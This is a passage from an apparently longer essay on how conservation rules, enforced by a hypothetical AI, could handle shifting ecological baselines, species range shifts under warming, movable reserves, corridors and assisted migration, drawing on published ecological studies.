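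If the plankton pattern also held on land, an AI that stopped protecting spruce and began protecting the birch and pine that replaced it would probably have to reclassify the valley again before long. The evidence for this is thin, because the analysis works in steps of 100,000 years, about one full ice-age cycle, and unlike trees, plankton drift freely. In their summary for TheScienceBreaker, the researchers give their warning about human time frames only conditionally. *A Conceptual Framework for Measuring Ecological Novelty*, by Staples, Blois and colleagues, notes that researchers still disagree about how to measure novelty.

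### Pauly's argument about fisheries

An AI can learn from fossils roughly what grew in a valley over thousands of years. For recent centuries, people rely more on documents and memory, and the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly argued in a one-page essay in 1995 that his own profession used both badly. Each generation of fisheries scientists, he wrote, took as its baseline the stock sizes and species mix at the start of its careers. Stocks then fell, and the next generation began from the lower level. As a result, scientists came to accept the slow disappearance of species, and they used the wrong reference points to measure the cost of overfishing and set targets for recovery.

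Pauly blamed this partly on his field's neglect of old observations. Astronomers use ancient records of sunspots and exploding stars, but fisheries scientists dismissed comparable reports as anecdotes. He gave the example of a colleague's grandfather, who fished in the Kattegat, between Denmark and Sweden, in the 1920s and complained that bluefin tuna kept getting tangled in his mackerel nets. Pauly considered this report as factual as a temperature reading, and it mattered because bluefin had since vanished from most of the North Sea. He wanted scientists to find ways to include such reports in their models. Such a report shows that tuna were present but not how many there were, and a breach test based on abundance would need a number.

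Kahn (2026), in *Environmental Generational Amnesia*, describes a similar process among the public, starting in childhood.

### Tests of whether people forget

Pauly described a mechanism without testing it. In 2009, Sarah Papworth and colleagues argued that a test requires evidence that the environment changed and that people's accounts of the change fit the measurements. If younger people then know less about the past than older people, the cause may be generational amnesia, a failure to pass knowledge on. If people who lived through a change believe that nothing changed, they have personal amnesia. Papworth's team found signs of both when they asked residents of a Yorkshire village about local birds. One of the researchers warned in Imperial College London's *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge* (2009) that time can warp individual and collective memories.

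In a later, larger test, *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*, Jones, Turvey and colleagues (2020) used online questionnaires about ten British bird species. They found generational amnesia and a few cases of personal amnesia, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020). For the house sparrow and the tree pipit, older participants were more likely to know how the birds were declining and to support protecting them.

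In Mexico's Gulf of California, old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day as young fishers had on theirs. At Arraial do Cabo in Brazil, *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries* (2014) reports that 73% of the older beach fishers considered one shark species overexploited, while beginners believed it was naturally rare there. If drafters consulted only the beginners, their rule would treat the shark's rarity as natural.

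Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, reviewed 73 studies containing 77 measures of how people perceived change. Older people held the higher baseline in 55 of the 64 measures that pointed clearly one way. That is 86%, or 71% if the 13 unclear measures stay in the count. The evidence is weaker than these percentages suggest:

- About 80% of the measures came from people such as fishers and farmers, and over half concerned climate. Only five concerned loss of biodiversity, and two of those were unclear.
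- Every study questioned people of different ages at one time. None followed a population to see whether its baseline fell.
- Most had no detailed historical data, so the reviewers could not tell how often older people remembered a past that was better than the real one.
- Fisheries researchers often set out to find differences between generations, and may not have published studies that found none.

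The reviewers thought false memories were unlikely to explain the overall pattern, because nearly all the studies took place where the environment really was deteriorating.

Two later studies found little evidence that older and younger people perceive their environment differently. Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery*, asked 1,018 people about changes in a rebuilt district of Harbin, China, and compared their answers with official data. Most people judged the changes correctly. How long they had known the place predicted their knowledge, but their age did not. In *Forest Degradation as a Potential Driver of Shifting Baseline Syndrome*, da Silva, Centeno-Alvarado and colleagues (2026) interviewed people in two communities in north-eastern Brazil about medicinal trees, expecting a wider gap between generations beside the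 more degraded forest. Perceptions were fairly stable across age groups.

Professionals may be less prone to the problem than Pauly feared. Interviews with 44 people who manage, monitor or set targets for birds in England showed no significant link between their experience and the bird numbers they considered current, highest or desirable. The sample was small, but the differences were also small, and the researchers calculated that a larger sample would probably not reveal an effect of practical importance.

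The shifting baseline is well supported for fishers but only modestly supported for forests. An enforcing AI with a complete archive would not forget past conditions, but it could adopt someone else's mistaken idea of a healthy ecosystem. *Reversing personal and institutional shifting baseline syndromes*, an article on Britain's national parks, distinguishes people who come to accept a degraded landscape from institutions that do. New Zealand's snapper show how an institution can make this mistake. Young snapper were missing from coastal nurseries that people regarded as healthy. Their absence was puzzling until *Overcoming Shifting Baselines* (2025) reconstructed where the fish used to grow up and concluded that the nurseries had degraded. An AI that learned "healthy" from recent surveys would repeat this error indefinitely.

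### Choosing a reference date

Drafters can stop a baseline from drifting by naming a year. IUCN counts extinctions from 1500, roughly when European ships began carrying species between continents. Its Red List of Ecosystems measures long-term losses from about 1750, the approximate start of industrialisation, and a later date would make many ecosystems look safer. Australian botanists also map vegetation as it stood before 1750, a generation before British settlement. The date of designation is the most practical choice, because surveyors can record the place that day.

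Whether an ecosystem appears to have declined or recovered can depend on the baseline year. In the river at Harbin, officials counted 79 species of fish in the 1970s, 56 in 1990, 34 in 2000 and, after cleaner water and restocking, 64 in 2020. The 2020 count is 19% below the 1970s count, 14% above the 1990 count and 88% above the 2000 count. All three comparisons are correct, so an enforcing AI could find a breach, a modest recovery or a large one.

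An early baseline date doesn't guarantee that a place was untouched by people. *Floristic homogenization of South Pacific islands commenced with human arrival* (2024) used 5,000 years of pollen from 13 islands and found that pairs of islands where people had settled had more similar plants than other pairs. People had reached many Pacific islands long before 1500, so a baseline from that year could already include their effects. *Biodiversity isn't measured in tons* (2026) criticises using any single year as a fixed baseline, as in England's scheme for offsetting damage from building, which relies on one survey. That survey might follow a drought or a storm, or an owner might clear the land beforehand. English law deals with the last problem by disregarding clearances made without planning permission since 30 January 2020.

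Some American forest managers prefer to use the historical range of variation. They estimate how much a feature, such as the area of old trees or the time between fires, varied over several centuries before industrial logging, and try to keep it within that range. This avoids treating the forest of one year as the only correct one and allows for natural fires.

The historical range is of little use in a small reserve. In 2000, Michael Wimberly and colleagues simulated 3,000 years of fires in the Oregon Coast Range. Across all 2.25 million hectares, old-growth forest usually covered between 25% and 75% of the land. Within a reserve of 40,000 hectares, it varied from 0 to 100%. The invented reserve has the same area if it is a square 20 km across. If its spruce cover fluctuated as much, even felling every tree would leave it within the range.

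Suppose the spruce was steadier, and that researchers have reconstructed its past. In 1500 grazing herds kept part of the valley open and spruce covered 45% of it. By 1750 the herds had gone, the climate was colder and the figure was 75%. Over the previous thousand years it stayed between 35% and 80%. The baselines then give these results for year fifty, when spruce covers 30% and warming alone would have left 40%:

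| Baseline | Required spruce cover | Shortfall in year fifty | Shortfall from warming alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 45% | 15 points | 5 points |
| 1750 | 75% | 45 points | 35 points |
| Designation | 60% | 30 points | 20 points |
| Historical range | 35% to 80% | 5 points | None until about year 63 |

Under the 1750 baseline, there is a 15-point shortfall on the day of designation, before anyone has been subject to the rule. To meet the 1500 baseline in an unchanged climate, the AI would have to bring back the herds. The historical range gives the most sensible finding in year 50, but only by chance. Cover fell below 35% in about year 42, and by then the pumps had removed about eight points without a breach being found. Even without the pumps, cover would breach the range from about year 63.

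### Baselines that move and baselines that stay

The invented reserve has already shown both ways a baseline can fail. Repeatedly resetting it hides the loss of spruce, while never changing it eventually means requiring spruce in a valley too warm for the trees. Every fixed figure in the table, including the historical range, will eventually lead to that requirement.

The two failures call for opposite corrections, so a compromise such as updating the baseline every fifty years would only produce some of each failure. A better baseline would change with the climate but not with damage done by people. The hypothetical baseline of 40% spruce does this. Fossil and historical records are useful here mainly for estimating that baseline, since they show how spruce responded to earlier changes. The original survey would still need to stay in the archive so that later officials could check whether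 each adjustment had a climatic reason.

### Warming without a close precedent

Those estimates assume that the future will resemble the past, and the resemblance is weak. At the end of the last ice age, the global average temperature rose by roughly 6°C over about 8,000 years, less than a tenth of a degree a century. It now rises by at least two tenths of a degree a decade, more than twenty times as fast. Some regions have warmed abruptly before, including Greenland, which warmed by several degrees within decades about 11,700 years ago. But species then moved across land without cities, motorways or wheat fields, and the warming began from a cold climate instead of a mild one.

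Some future climates will also lie outside the range that any living forest has experienced. Williams, Jackson and Kutzbach (2007), in *Projected distributions of novel and disappearing climates by 2100 AD*, projected that under high emissions, 12% to 39% of the world's land would have a climate by 2100 that exists nowhere today. Between 10% and 48% would lose a climate that would no longer exist anywhere. Models fitted to present forests have no data from those new climates, and fossils offer only loose analogies.

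Based on pollen records, Staples and his colleagues expect warming to keep producing new plant communities for millennia after temperatures stop rising. Even if emissions ended this century, an AI enforcing ecosystem protections could therefore still have to distinguish changes caused by the climate from changes with other causes in 2500.

Old records cannot show how fast a spruce forest declines over fifty years of rapid warming, because a typical core cannot resolve so short a period. The AI would have to observe that decline itself, in this reserve and in similar forests without pumps, and it could begin only once it was switched on.

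## Measured and modelled range shifts against fixed boundaries

A new enforcing AI could draw on decades of other people's observations. In 1985 the conservationists Robert Peters and Joan Darling warned that species would move while the boundaries of their reserves stayed fixed. *Racing against change*, a review of how species spread and survive, calls this warning prescient. Biologists have since measured the movement by revisiting places that earlier surveyors described. For example, if a butterfly's northernmost colony was 60 km further north in 2005 than in 1975, the northern edge of its range moved 20 km a decade.

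### What the surveys found

Chen, Hill and colleagues (2011), in *Rapid range shifts of species associated with high levels of climate warming*, pooled studies of range shifts. The median shift was 16.9 km a decade towards a pole, about three times as fast as earlier estimates, and 11.0 metres a decade uphill, about twice as fast. Species had moved furthest where the climate had warmed most, and on average their poleward movement kept up with the temperature. A rule whose boundary moved with temperature would suit that average, but individual species varied greatly around it.

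Two larger syntheses found a less consistent pattern. Lenoir, Bertrand and colleagues (2020), in *Species better track climate warming in the oceans than on land*, assembled 30,534 range shifts from 258 studies. Marine species had moved towards the poles at 5.92 km a year. Land species had moved at 1.11 km a year, but this estimate was so uncertain that the true figure could be zero. Where people had heavily altered the land, species tended to move in the opposite direction to the temperature zones. Lenoir's team suspected that the 2011 average was higher because it included some marine molluscs and algae. On mountains, land species moved uphill, but much more slowly than the temperature zones.

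Rubenstein, Weiskopf and colleagues (2023), in *Climate change and the global redistribution of biodiversity*, found that only 46.6% of 29,881 range shifts were in the direction expected under warming (towards a pole, uphill or into deeper water). The average movement on land was still poleward and uphill, because a few fast-moving species can shift the average while most stay put or move the other way.

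| Synthesis | Towards a pole, per decade | Uphill, per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, median | 16.9 km | 11.0 m |
| Lenoir and colleagues, land species, mean | 11.1 km, possibly zero | 17.8 m |
| Lenoir and colleagues, marine species, mean | 59.2 km | |
| Rubenstein and colleagues, all species, mean | 11.8 km | 9 m |

The share that moved as expected depends on how researchers count. Rubenstein's team counted a population as a failure if it stayed put or moved too little to rule out chance. *Mechanisms, detection and impacts of species redistributions under climate change* (Lawlor, Comte and colleagues, 2024) ignored statistical significance and compared each shift with the local direction of temperature change. By that count, 59% went the expected way, 35% went the opposite way and 6% did not move. *Mosaics of climatic stress across species' ranges* cites older literature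 that puts the share at 80–92%. The lower figures deserve more trust because they come from far larger collections that include species that did not move.

Local climates explain few of the exceptions. Lawlor's team found that temperature zones had moved against the global pattern in only about 2% of the mountain study areas and 5% of the latitudinal ones. Rain, habitat and other species probably matter more. In New England, American red squirrels have moved downhill despite milder winters, apparently because red spruce forest is recovering there, according to Mongabay's *Wildlife's unpredictable movements make climate change planning difficult* (2026). *Counterintuitive Range Shifts May Be Explained by Climate Induced Changes*, a 2025 review, collects cases in which plants moved uphill, perhaps faster because they left their enemies behind. It also suggests that some species lag because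 the species they depend on move slowly.

*Inconsistent Range Shifts within Species Highlight Idiosyncratic Responses to Climate Warming* compared 273 species that researchers had surveyed in more than one region. In half of the paired comparisons, the same species had responded in different directions in the two regions. This weakens the case for judging the invented reserve against a similar forest without pumps, unless that forest is close enough to share its soils, rainfall and neighbouring species.

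The records also cover regions and species unevenly. About 90% of the estimates in Rubenstein's review come from the Northern Hemisphere, and the team searched only in English. In the database compiled by Lawlor's team, 84% of the estimates concern insects and their relatives, vascular plants or birds in Europe or North America. Study methods also affect the results. In the analysis by Lenoir's team, differences in method explained on average 36% of the variation in the speed of range shifts, while the kind of organism and the part of its range explained 10%. In *Genetic Diversity Impacts Climate‐Induced Species Range Shifts*, a 2026 analysis, method accounted for more than half of the variation the models explained, and climate velocity accounted for about 9%.

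Newer work adds data but doesn't remove these problems. *BioShifts v2 and BioShiftR* (2026) merges two earlier databases and attaches climate measurements to each record. According to iDiv, a German biodiversity research centre, the largest study of butterflies so far found that 80% of 1,758 species had expanded their ranges and 27% had lost part of theirs, with many doing both in different places. The researchers collected records of range shifts, so species that had not moved were unlikely to be included. Xinhua's *Global study finds butterflies on the move as climate warms* (2026) lists Central Africa, Southeast Asia, New Guinea and the Amazon Basin among the places with large gaps in monitoring. An AI protecting a forest there would have much less data on local species than one in Bavaria.

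### Newcomers arrive before residents leave

Rubenstein's team found that the leading edge of a range, where a species is expanding into cooler places, moved 19.7 km a decade, while the trailing edge, where the climate is becoming too warm, moved only 0.5 km. At these speeds, an advancing species would cross the invented 20 km reserve in about ten years, and a retreating one would take 400.

A warming reserve may therefore gain species for decades before it loses many. Under a rule based on the number of species, this would count as an improvement, even as long-established species stopped reproducing. A rule that required only the presence of each listed species might not be breached for a century.

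The 400 years should not reassure anyone, though, because only about 12% of the estimates concern trailing edges, and people notice the arrival of a new bird more easily than the slow disappearance of an old one. In a study of 5,151 species published in June 2026, 45% had died out in the warmest places where earlier surveyors had recorded them, according to Down To Earth's *Climate change driving more local extinctions in temperate species than tropical ones*. Gains in cooler places did not make up for the losses. A species can vanish from many warm sites while the outermost edge of its range barely moves, so an AI should count populations and seedlings instead of waiting for the last tree to die.

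### How long a climate stays in a reserve

Climate velocity is the speed at which one would have to travel to stay in the same climate. To calculate it for temperature, researchers divide the warming per year by the change in temperature per kilometre across the ground. Suppose the climate warms by 0.03°C a year. On a plain where the temperature falls by 0.7°C for every 100 km towards the pole, the velocity is 0.03 divided by 0.007, or about 4.3 km a year. On a hillside that rises 100 metres per kilometre, where the air cools by 6.5°C per 1,000 metres of height, it is 0.03 divided by 0.65, or about 46 metres a year.

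Scott Loarie and colleagues mapped this speed worldwide in 2009. It averaged 0.42 km a year, according to Scientific American's *Velocity of Climate Change Varies from Mountain to Marsh*, with a peak of 1.26 km a year in flooded grasslands. They also estimated residence time, the width of a reserve divided by the climate velocity. Only 8% of the world's protected areas had a residence time above 100 years. At the average speed, a reserve would need to be 42 km across to have a residence time of 100 years.

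The invented reserve is 20 km across, so temperatures shifting at 0.4 km a year would cross it in 50 years. With warming of 0.03°C a year, that speed implies that the land rises about 230 metres from one side to the other, making the top about 1.5°C cooler than the bottom. After 50 years the climate has warmed by 1.5°C, so the coolest part of the reserve is as warm as the warmest part was at designation, and the original temperature range has moved outside the boundary.

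The spruce may still be there after the original climate has gone. In the example, warming alone would have left 40% cover in year fifty. Spruce can tolerate a range of temperatures much wider than 1.5°C, and mature trees can survive for decades in a climate where their seeds no longer sprout. Residence time measures only how long the original climate lasts, so drafters who used it as the rule's expiry date would remove protection while much of the forest was still standing.

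In 2011 Michael Burrows and colleagues used temperatures recorded since 1960 to calculate a median climate velocity on land of 27.3 km a decade. At that speed the invented reserve would keep its climate for about seven years. Most of the difference from Loarie's figure is probably due to resolution. Loarie's team worked with squares about 1 km across, while Burrows's team used squares about 100 km across, which average out the hills and their short routes to cooler air. A rule that mentioned climate velocity would have to fix the size of the squares, or an enforcing AI could change its velocity estimate sevenfold by switching maps.

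In 2016 Solomon Dobrowski and Sean Parks identified a second problem, which is that climate velocity measures the distance to a matching climate but not the conditions along the way. A cold-loving plant on one mountain may have a suitable summit 30 km away, with a hot valley in between. Dobrowski and Parks added up the unsuitable temperatures along such routes in North America and found that mountains were more isolated than velocity alone suggested, while plains, where velocity is high, had few such obstacles.

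### Forecasting what a reserve could hold

Researchers use two kinds of model to predict which species a reserve will suit, because climate velocity does not measure this. A climate-analogue model takes the temperature and rainfall forecast for a place and finds the closest match in today's climate. If a spruce valley in 2070 will have the current climate of a valley 150 km to the south, where oak and beech grow, the model labels the spruce valley as future oak and beech habitat.

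Dobrowski and colleagues applied this method to the whole world in 2021, using ecoregions, which are large areas with distinctive sets of species, and biomes, which are broader classes such as desert or tropical forest. With 2°C of warming, about half the world's land would have a climate that now belongs to a different ecoregion, and nearly a quarter would have one from a different biome. In 87% of ecoregions, countries could not protect 30% of the area using land that was intact, unprotected and likely to keep its climate.

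Parks and colleagues (2022) calculated that at 2°C of warming, 24% of the climates now under protection would lose that protection, while 36% of protected land would gain climates that no reserve had held before. Paul Elsen and colleagues (2020) found that by 2070 most countries would fail to keep more than 90% of their available climates protected at current levels. Spreading reserves evenly across a country's climates helped more than adding area. Both results support a rule that covers a network of reserves, because no single reserve can hold its climate but another may receive it.

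Species-distribution models work on one species at a time. A researcher collects records of where the species lives, looks up the climate at each place and fits a curve that gives the probability of finding the species in a given climate. Suppose spruce grows in 80% of the map squares where July averages 15°C and in 20% of those where it averages 17°C. If a square warms from 15°C to 17°C, the model lowers the probability of finding spruce there from 80% to 20%.

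Neither method shows that a species will be present. The oak in the southern valley would need 1,500 years to reach the northern one, 150 km away, even at 100 metres a year, which is faster than the revised estimates for beech and red maple after the ice age. In the simulations described in *Models used for Red List assessments underestimate climate-related extinction risk*, some virtual species died out because they could not spread fast enough, although suitable habitat remained further north. The curve can also underestimate how much warmth a species can tolerate, because a competitor that arrived first may be keeping it out of warm places where it could survive.

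Wang, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Climate-induced range shifts support local plant diversity but don't reduce extinction risk*, gave each of 67,664 plant species, 18% of the world's flora, its own speed of movement, whereas many forecasts assume that plants either never move or move without limit. In their projections to the end of the century, movement helped to maintain the number of species in a given place but did not lower the number at risk of extinction. A reserve can thus keep its species count while the world loses species, which is another reason to distrust a rule based on counts.

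Another 2026 study tested models against nearly 10,000 observed shifts. Species had moved faster than predicted in almost two-thirds of cases, and Mongabay reports that the median speed was four times the prediction. *Changement climatique et biodiversité* (2026), a release from UPJV, the French university where some of the researchers work, says "up to" four times in its title, a weaker claim. The release concludes that the models need to include more of the factors known to affect movement. According to USGS, the American government's earth-science agency, comparing models with observed movement also helps managers understand the models' limits.

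Such errors would matter in the invented reserve, where warming alone reduced spruce cover by 20 points in fifty years. If the AI's model underestimated this response by a factor of four, it would predict a loss of 5 points and a healthy cover of 55%. Because actual cover is 30%, the AI would attribute 25 points of loss to the pumps instead of 10, and the owners would have good reason to challenge the finding.

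A model is more trustworthy if it correctly predicts known past changes. *Paleorecords Reveal Biological Mechanisms Crucial for Reliable Species Range Shift Projections* (2025) tested models this way and found that those describing biological mechanisms performed better than those that only match species to climates. A drafter who needs a hypothetical baseline should probably require the AI to use a model that describes these mechanisms and has been tested against fossil records.

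### A boundary that follows the species or the climate

A movable reserve changes location to keep serving the same purpose. Most practical experience with such reserves comes from the sea, where a boundary can be a set of coordinates on a ship's screen. North of Hawaii, American government scientists publish a map called TurtleWatch to advise longline crews to avoid water between about 17.5°C and 18.5°C, where crews have accidentally caught many loggerhead turtles. The area is defined by temperature, and satellite data show where it is. Off California, Elliott Hazen and colleagues (2018) combined daily ocean data with models of where swordfish, turtles, sharks and sea lions were likely to be. They estimated that movable closures could be two to ten times smaller than the existing fixed ones and still protect the endangered animals.

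These systems follow animals from day to day, so they offer little evidence about boundaries that drift for centuries. They also use a proxy for the animals' location, such as water temperature, so a rule that named 18°C would protect the wrong area if turtles came to prefer warmer water. *Ocean currents modify the coupling between climate change and biogeographical shifts* found that the speed of warming alone explained about 40% of the variation in 270 marine shifts, while a model that included currents and the kind of species explained 66%. In a 2024 study that Mongabay describes, fish populations that moved poleward by about 17 km a year shrank by half over a decade, so a reserve that followed the animals directly could track such a population perfectly and still end up protecting far fewer fish.

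On land, the hypothetical reserve would move uphill by 0.4 km a year. Each year it would gain a strip 0.4 km by 20 km, or 800 hectares, at the top and release the same area at the bottom. By year fifty it would share no ground with the original reserve. Because mature trees can survive after the climate stops suiting their species, the released strips would still contain standing spruce, and a timber company could fell 800 hectares of old forest every year without breaking the rule.

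If the boundary followed the spruce itself, the pumps' owners could make their illegal pumping legal by continuing it. Taking water would kill the lowest trees, and the edge of the forest would retreat uphill, leaving the pumps outside the reserve. A boundary tied to temperature would remove that incentive, because no landowner can change the regional climate, but it would give power to whoever chooses the map and the model. Landowners above the reserve would also have a reason to clear their forest before the boundary reached it.

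The drafters could require the reserve to add new land before releasing any, and to keep old land until its trees had died of natural causes. That would close the loophole for loggers, but if nothing were released for fifty years, the protected area would double from 400 to 800 square kilometres, and someone would have to buy or restrict the extra land. The AI would also still have to decide why each tree had died.

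Temporary habitat contracts are an alternative where habitat can be created quickly. In California's Central Valley, the BirdReturns programme pays rice farmers to flood their fields for a few weeks when migrating shorebirds need shallow water. Farmers bid for the payments, and researchers use birdwatchers' records and satellite images to choose where and when to buy. The rule fixes how many hectares of water are needed, at what depth and in which weeks. Mark Reynolds and colleagues (2017) reported that the approach filled gaps in habitat at low cost.

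A long-lived rule could hold such a quantity steady while the fields changed. The likely abuse is that a farmer collects payment for flooding he would have done anyway, so an AI would need to estimate what each field would have looked like without the contract. The arrangement also ends when the payments stop. It can't work for old spruce forest, because no landowner can supply it for just a season.

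### Corridors and varied terrain

Corridors leave the reserves where they are and protect the routes between them. The constant in the rule is species' ability to move from one place to another. In 2016 Jenny McGuire, Joshua Lawler and colleagues estimated that only 41% of natural land in the United States was connected well enough for species to follow their climate, and less than 2% in the east. Corridors through farmed and settled country would raise the national figure to 65%. These figures come from maps and climate models, but Ellen Damschen and colleagues tested corridors in a field experiment in South Carolina. They cut patches of open habitat into pine forest and linked some of them with strips of the same habitat. After almost two decades, the linked patches held nearly 14% more plant species than the isolated ones.

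The experiment shows that connections help plants to spread between similar patches a short distance apart. Helping species follow a changing climate is harder. Lawler told Mongabay that most corridors in the western United States link areas of habitat that suit species today, and few lead to places that will suit them later. Florida is an exception. In 2021 the state designated a network of 18 million acres (about 73,000 square kilometres), partly so that the Florida panther can move north as the sea rises. Coester (2026), in *Climate change exposes gaps in Europe's protected-area network*, describes a study that maps easier routes for Europe's large mammals, taking into account the energy they spend crossing different terrain.

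A breach test that only checks whether anyone has blocked a corridor is simple but easy to abuse. A developer could leave a lane 20 metres wide between two warehouses, and it would pass even if no lynx ever used it. An AI could use cameras and DNA from animals on both sides to check whether they still mixed. For trees, evidence of mixing might take a century to appear, so the rule would also need a minimum width. Lawler doubts that corridors alone are enough and would like farmland to become more "porous", for instance by leaving some fields fallow every few years. That would require the rule to cover land far outside any reserve.

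Conservationists call the last of the six candidate definitions, physical variety with room to move, "conserving nature's stage". Mark Anderson and Charles Ferree provided its best-known evidence in 2010. They compared 14 American states and three Canadian provinces and found that the number of rock types, the latitude, the range of elevations and the amount of limestone-like bedrock together explained 94% of the differences in the number of species. With four predictors and only 17 places, a close fit is easier to get by chance. But they also examined about 18,700 locations of 885 rare species and found that 40% of the species each lived on only one class of rock. Species that depend this closely on their rock would benefit from a rule that protected every class.

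This definition is the easiest for an AI to enforce, because the AI can compare bedrock and slopes with the original survey to within centimetres. A reserve with more varied terrain also keeps its climate for longer. If the invented reserve rose 1,000 metres across its 20 km instead of 230, its climate velocity would fall to about 92 metres a year and its residence time would rise from 50 years to about 217, although species at the summit still could not move any higher.

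A rule that protected only the terrain would allow someone to fell every tree on a slope, because the slope could keep its shape. The owner of a rich valley floor might also offer to exchange it for a rocky hillside with the same range of elevations, and the AI would need to know which soils, wet ground and sheltered hollows would be lost. Some of the physical setting can change too, since warming can dry out a bog or thaw frozen ground, and rising seas can cover a coast. The terrain rule therefore works best alongside a ban on particular acts, such as felling and drainage, and with open routes to other reserves. Without those routes, a species' seeds may be unable to reach a cool north-facing slope that has the right rock and temperature.

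## Moving species on purpose: trials, invasion records and expert opinion

Assisted migration means deliberately moving a species outside its historical range to places where people expect the climate to suit it. It could save species that spread too slowly to keep up with climate change, but it creates a new kind of case for an enforcing AI. If a forester plants oak in a spruce reserve, the AI has to determine whether the oak is part of what the rule protects, a threat to it, or neither.

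### The dispute among ecologists

The idea dates from 1985 (Williams and Dumroese 2013, *Growing Assisted Migration*) but drew little attention until 2007. That year, *A framework for debate of assisted migration in an era of climate change*, by Jason McLachlan, Jessica Hellmann and Mark Schwartz, described three possible policies. Conservationists could move many species soon if they expected warming to cause many extinctions and trusted ecologists to foresee most side effects. They could move none if they feared the side effects more than the extinctions. Or they could move a species only under certain conditions, such as good evidence that it was in danger and could not spread by itself.

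Hunter (2007), in *Climate Change and Moving Species*, argued that species, receiving sites and projects each vary by degree in how acceptable they are. The following year Hoegh-Guldberg, Hughes and colleagues (2008), in *Assisted colonization and rapid climate change*, offered a decision framework. According to Mongabay's *Moving species may be only way to save them from climate change* (2008), the framework allows a move to be considered only if the species is at high risk of extinction and the risk of damage to the receiving place is low. Camille Parmesan, one of the team, ruled out taking polar bears to Antarctica because they would probably wipe out penguins. Another member, Chris Thomas, ruled out moves between continents.

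An enforcing AI could easily follow such a framework if somebody supplied the two risks. Ricciardi and Simberloff (2009), in *Assisted colonization is not a viable conservation strategy*, argued that nobody can, because the best predictor of the harm a species will do is the harm it has already done elsewhere, and most candidates for rescue have never lived elsewhere. Closely related species can spread very differently. People brought both the house sparrow and the tree sparrow to North America in the nineteenth century, and the house sparrow overran most of the continent while the tree sparrow barely spread. Rare species can also do harm, since a tilapia that is critically endangered in Lake Victoria is a pest in other African reservoirs. Ricciardi and Simberloff thought that weighing one unknowable probability against another would give "a false sense of scientific certainty", so they would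 reject assisted migration as a precaution. They also worried that it would encourage amateurs and distract from saving habitat.

Several replies appeared in the same journal within months. Fazey and Fischer (2009), in *Assisted colonization is a techno-fix*, shared the worry that talk of moving species would make policymakers too optimistic. Schlaepfer, Helenbrook and colleagues (2009), in *Assisted colonization*, treated the decision as a choice between management actions, and between values, under uncertainty. Schwartz, Hellmann and McLachlan called the precautionary principle "misguided advice" on moving species, because leaving a species where it is can also cause an irreversible loss. They seem right about the principle, but their reply doesn't provide the missing probabilities.

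IUCN's 2013 guidelines take a cautious middle position. They define assisted colonisation as releasing a species outside its indigenous range, based on historical records or physical evidence, to prevent its extinction. They call for a risk assessment and an exit strategy, and advise against going ahead where the risks remain highly uncertain. If Ricciardi and Simberloff are right about how little ecologists can predict, a strict reading of that advice would stop nearly every move. Practice has been looser. The Nature Conservancy's *Assisted Migration as a Climate Resilience Strategy for Conservation* (2024) documents the moves the American land charity already makes and gives its staff guidelines. *A policy scan related to assisted migration* (Cooke, Vermey and colleagues, 2024) found major gaps in Canadian policy.

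### Six species moved for conservation

Very few of these arguments rest on trials. Twardek, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *The application of assisted migration as a climate change adaptation tactic*, searched for every case in which people moved a species in response to climate change or researchers later interpreted a move that way. They found 204 studies, counting each species in each article as one. Of these, 127 were experiments, 71 were moves that people had made for other reasons, mostly forestry, and only six were attempts at conservation.

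The median study followed the moved organisms for two years. Nearly all measured whether individuals survived or grew, and 11 measured populations or communities. Four measured the effects on species already living in the new location, which is the evidence an enforcing AI would need most. The search leaned towards North America and missed articles that did not mention climate, so there are probably more cases, but nothing suggests that those were followed for longer.

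Two of the six are British butterflies. Willis, Hill and colleagues (2009), in *Assisted colonization in a changing climate*, used climate models to choose two old quarries in northern England. In 1999 and 2000 they released about 600 small skippers about 35 km beyond the edge of their range, and in 2000 about 500 marbled whites about 65 km beyond theirs. Between the first survey and the sixth year, the area occupied by the skippers grew from 0.17 to 3.64 hectares, and the area occupied by the marbled whites grew from 7.2 to 17.8 hectares. Both populations were still there after eight years.

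Most of the butterflies, however, stayed within 1 km of the release point. At the average climate velocity of 0.42 km a year, the climate would have moved about 2.5 km during those six years. The trial shows that butterflies can live in places they had failed to reach, but it is weaker evidence that one move is enough. Rescuers might have to move them again every few decades.

In Sweden, researchers released an endangered butterfly, Oberthür's grizzled skipper, at six sites about 70 km beyond its northern limit. After eight years it survived at two sites, and at one of them it had founded a lasting group of populations. In China, botanists planted two rare trees in a reserve north of their ranges and tracked one for two years and the other for five, both short periods in a tree's life. Every grafted camellia was alive after two years, 390 km from the only wild population, and pollinators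 visited the flowers. Of the magnolia relatives planted 202 km north, 96% of the grafted seedlings and 64% of the ordinary ones were alive after five years, lower rates than among those planted at home.

The sixth case had no scientific design. The Florida torreya is an endangered conifer that grows wild only in a small area around the Florida panhandle, where new diseases and probably warming have killed most of the trees. In the early 2000s a group of volunteers, the Torreya Guardians, began moving seeds and seedlings north under an exception in American law that leaves private planting largely unrestricted. Some plantings have thrived, while those in colder states such as Wisconsin and New Hampshire survive but struggle. Nobody planted matched groups, so it is unclear how much of the difference the climate caused.

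### The western swamp tortoise

The best-documented trial with a threatened animal involves the western swamp tortoise, which lives in one small group of seasonal swamps near Perth, Australia. The tortoise feeds only in water. Its swamps once held water for up to seven months a year, but with less rain they now hold it for three or four. Models suggest that wetlands on the cooler south coast will be ideal for the tortoise in 30 to 50 years, so researchers needed to find out whether it could already live there.

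The NESP Threatened Species Recovery Hub, a research programme of the Australian government, describes two trials with tortoises. In 2016 the team released 35 zoo-bred juveniles: 11 at a northern site that already held tortoises, and 12 at each of two southern wetlands about 300 km beyond the natural range. Over six months, the animals at one southern wetland grew about as much as those in the north, although the spring was unusually cold. Those at the other did not gain weight consistently in that trial or in a second one in 2018, probably because there were too few tadpoles to eat when the water was warm enough for the tortoises to feed.

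Even the better wetland was unsuitable, because several tortoises walked onto private land to spend the dry summer. Foxes probably killed some animals, and others lost their radio transmitters and vanished. The permit required the team to return the rest to the zoo. In *Assisted colonisation trials for the western swamp turtle*, Bouma, Kuchling and colleagues (2020) therefore presented these as early results and asked for longer trials.

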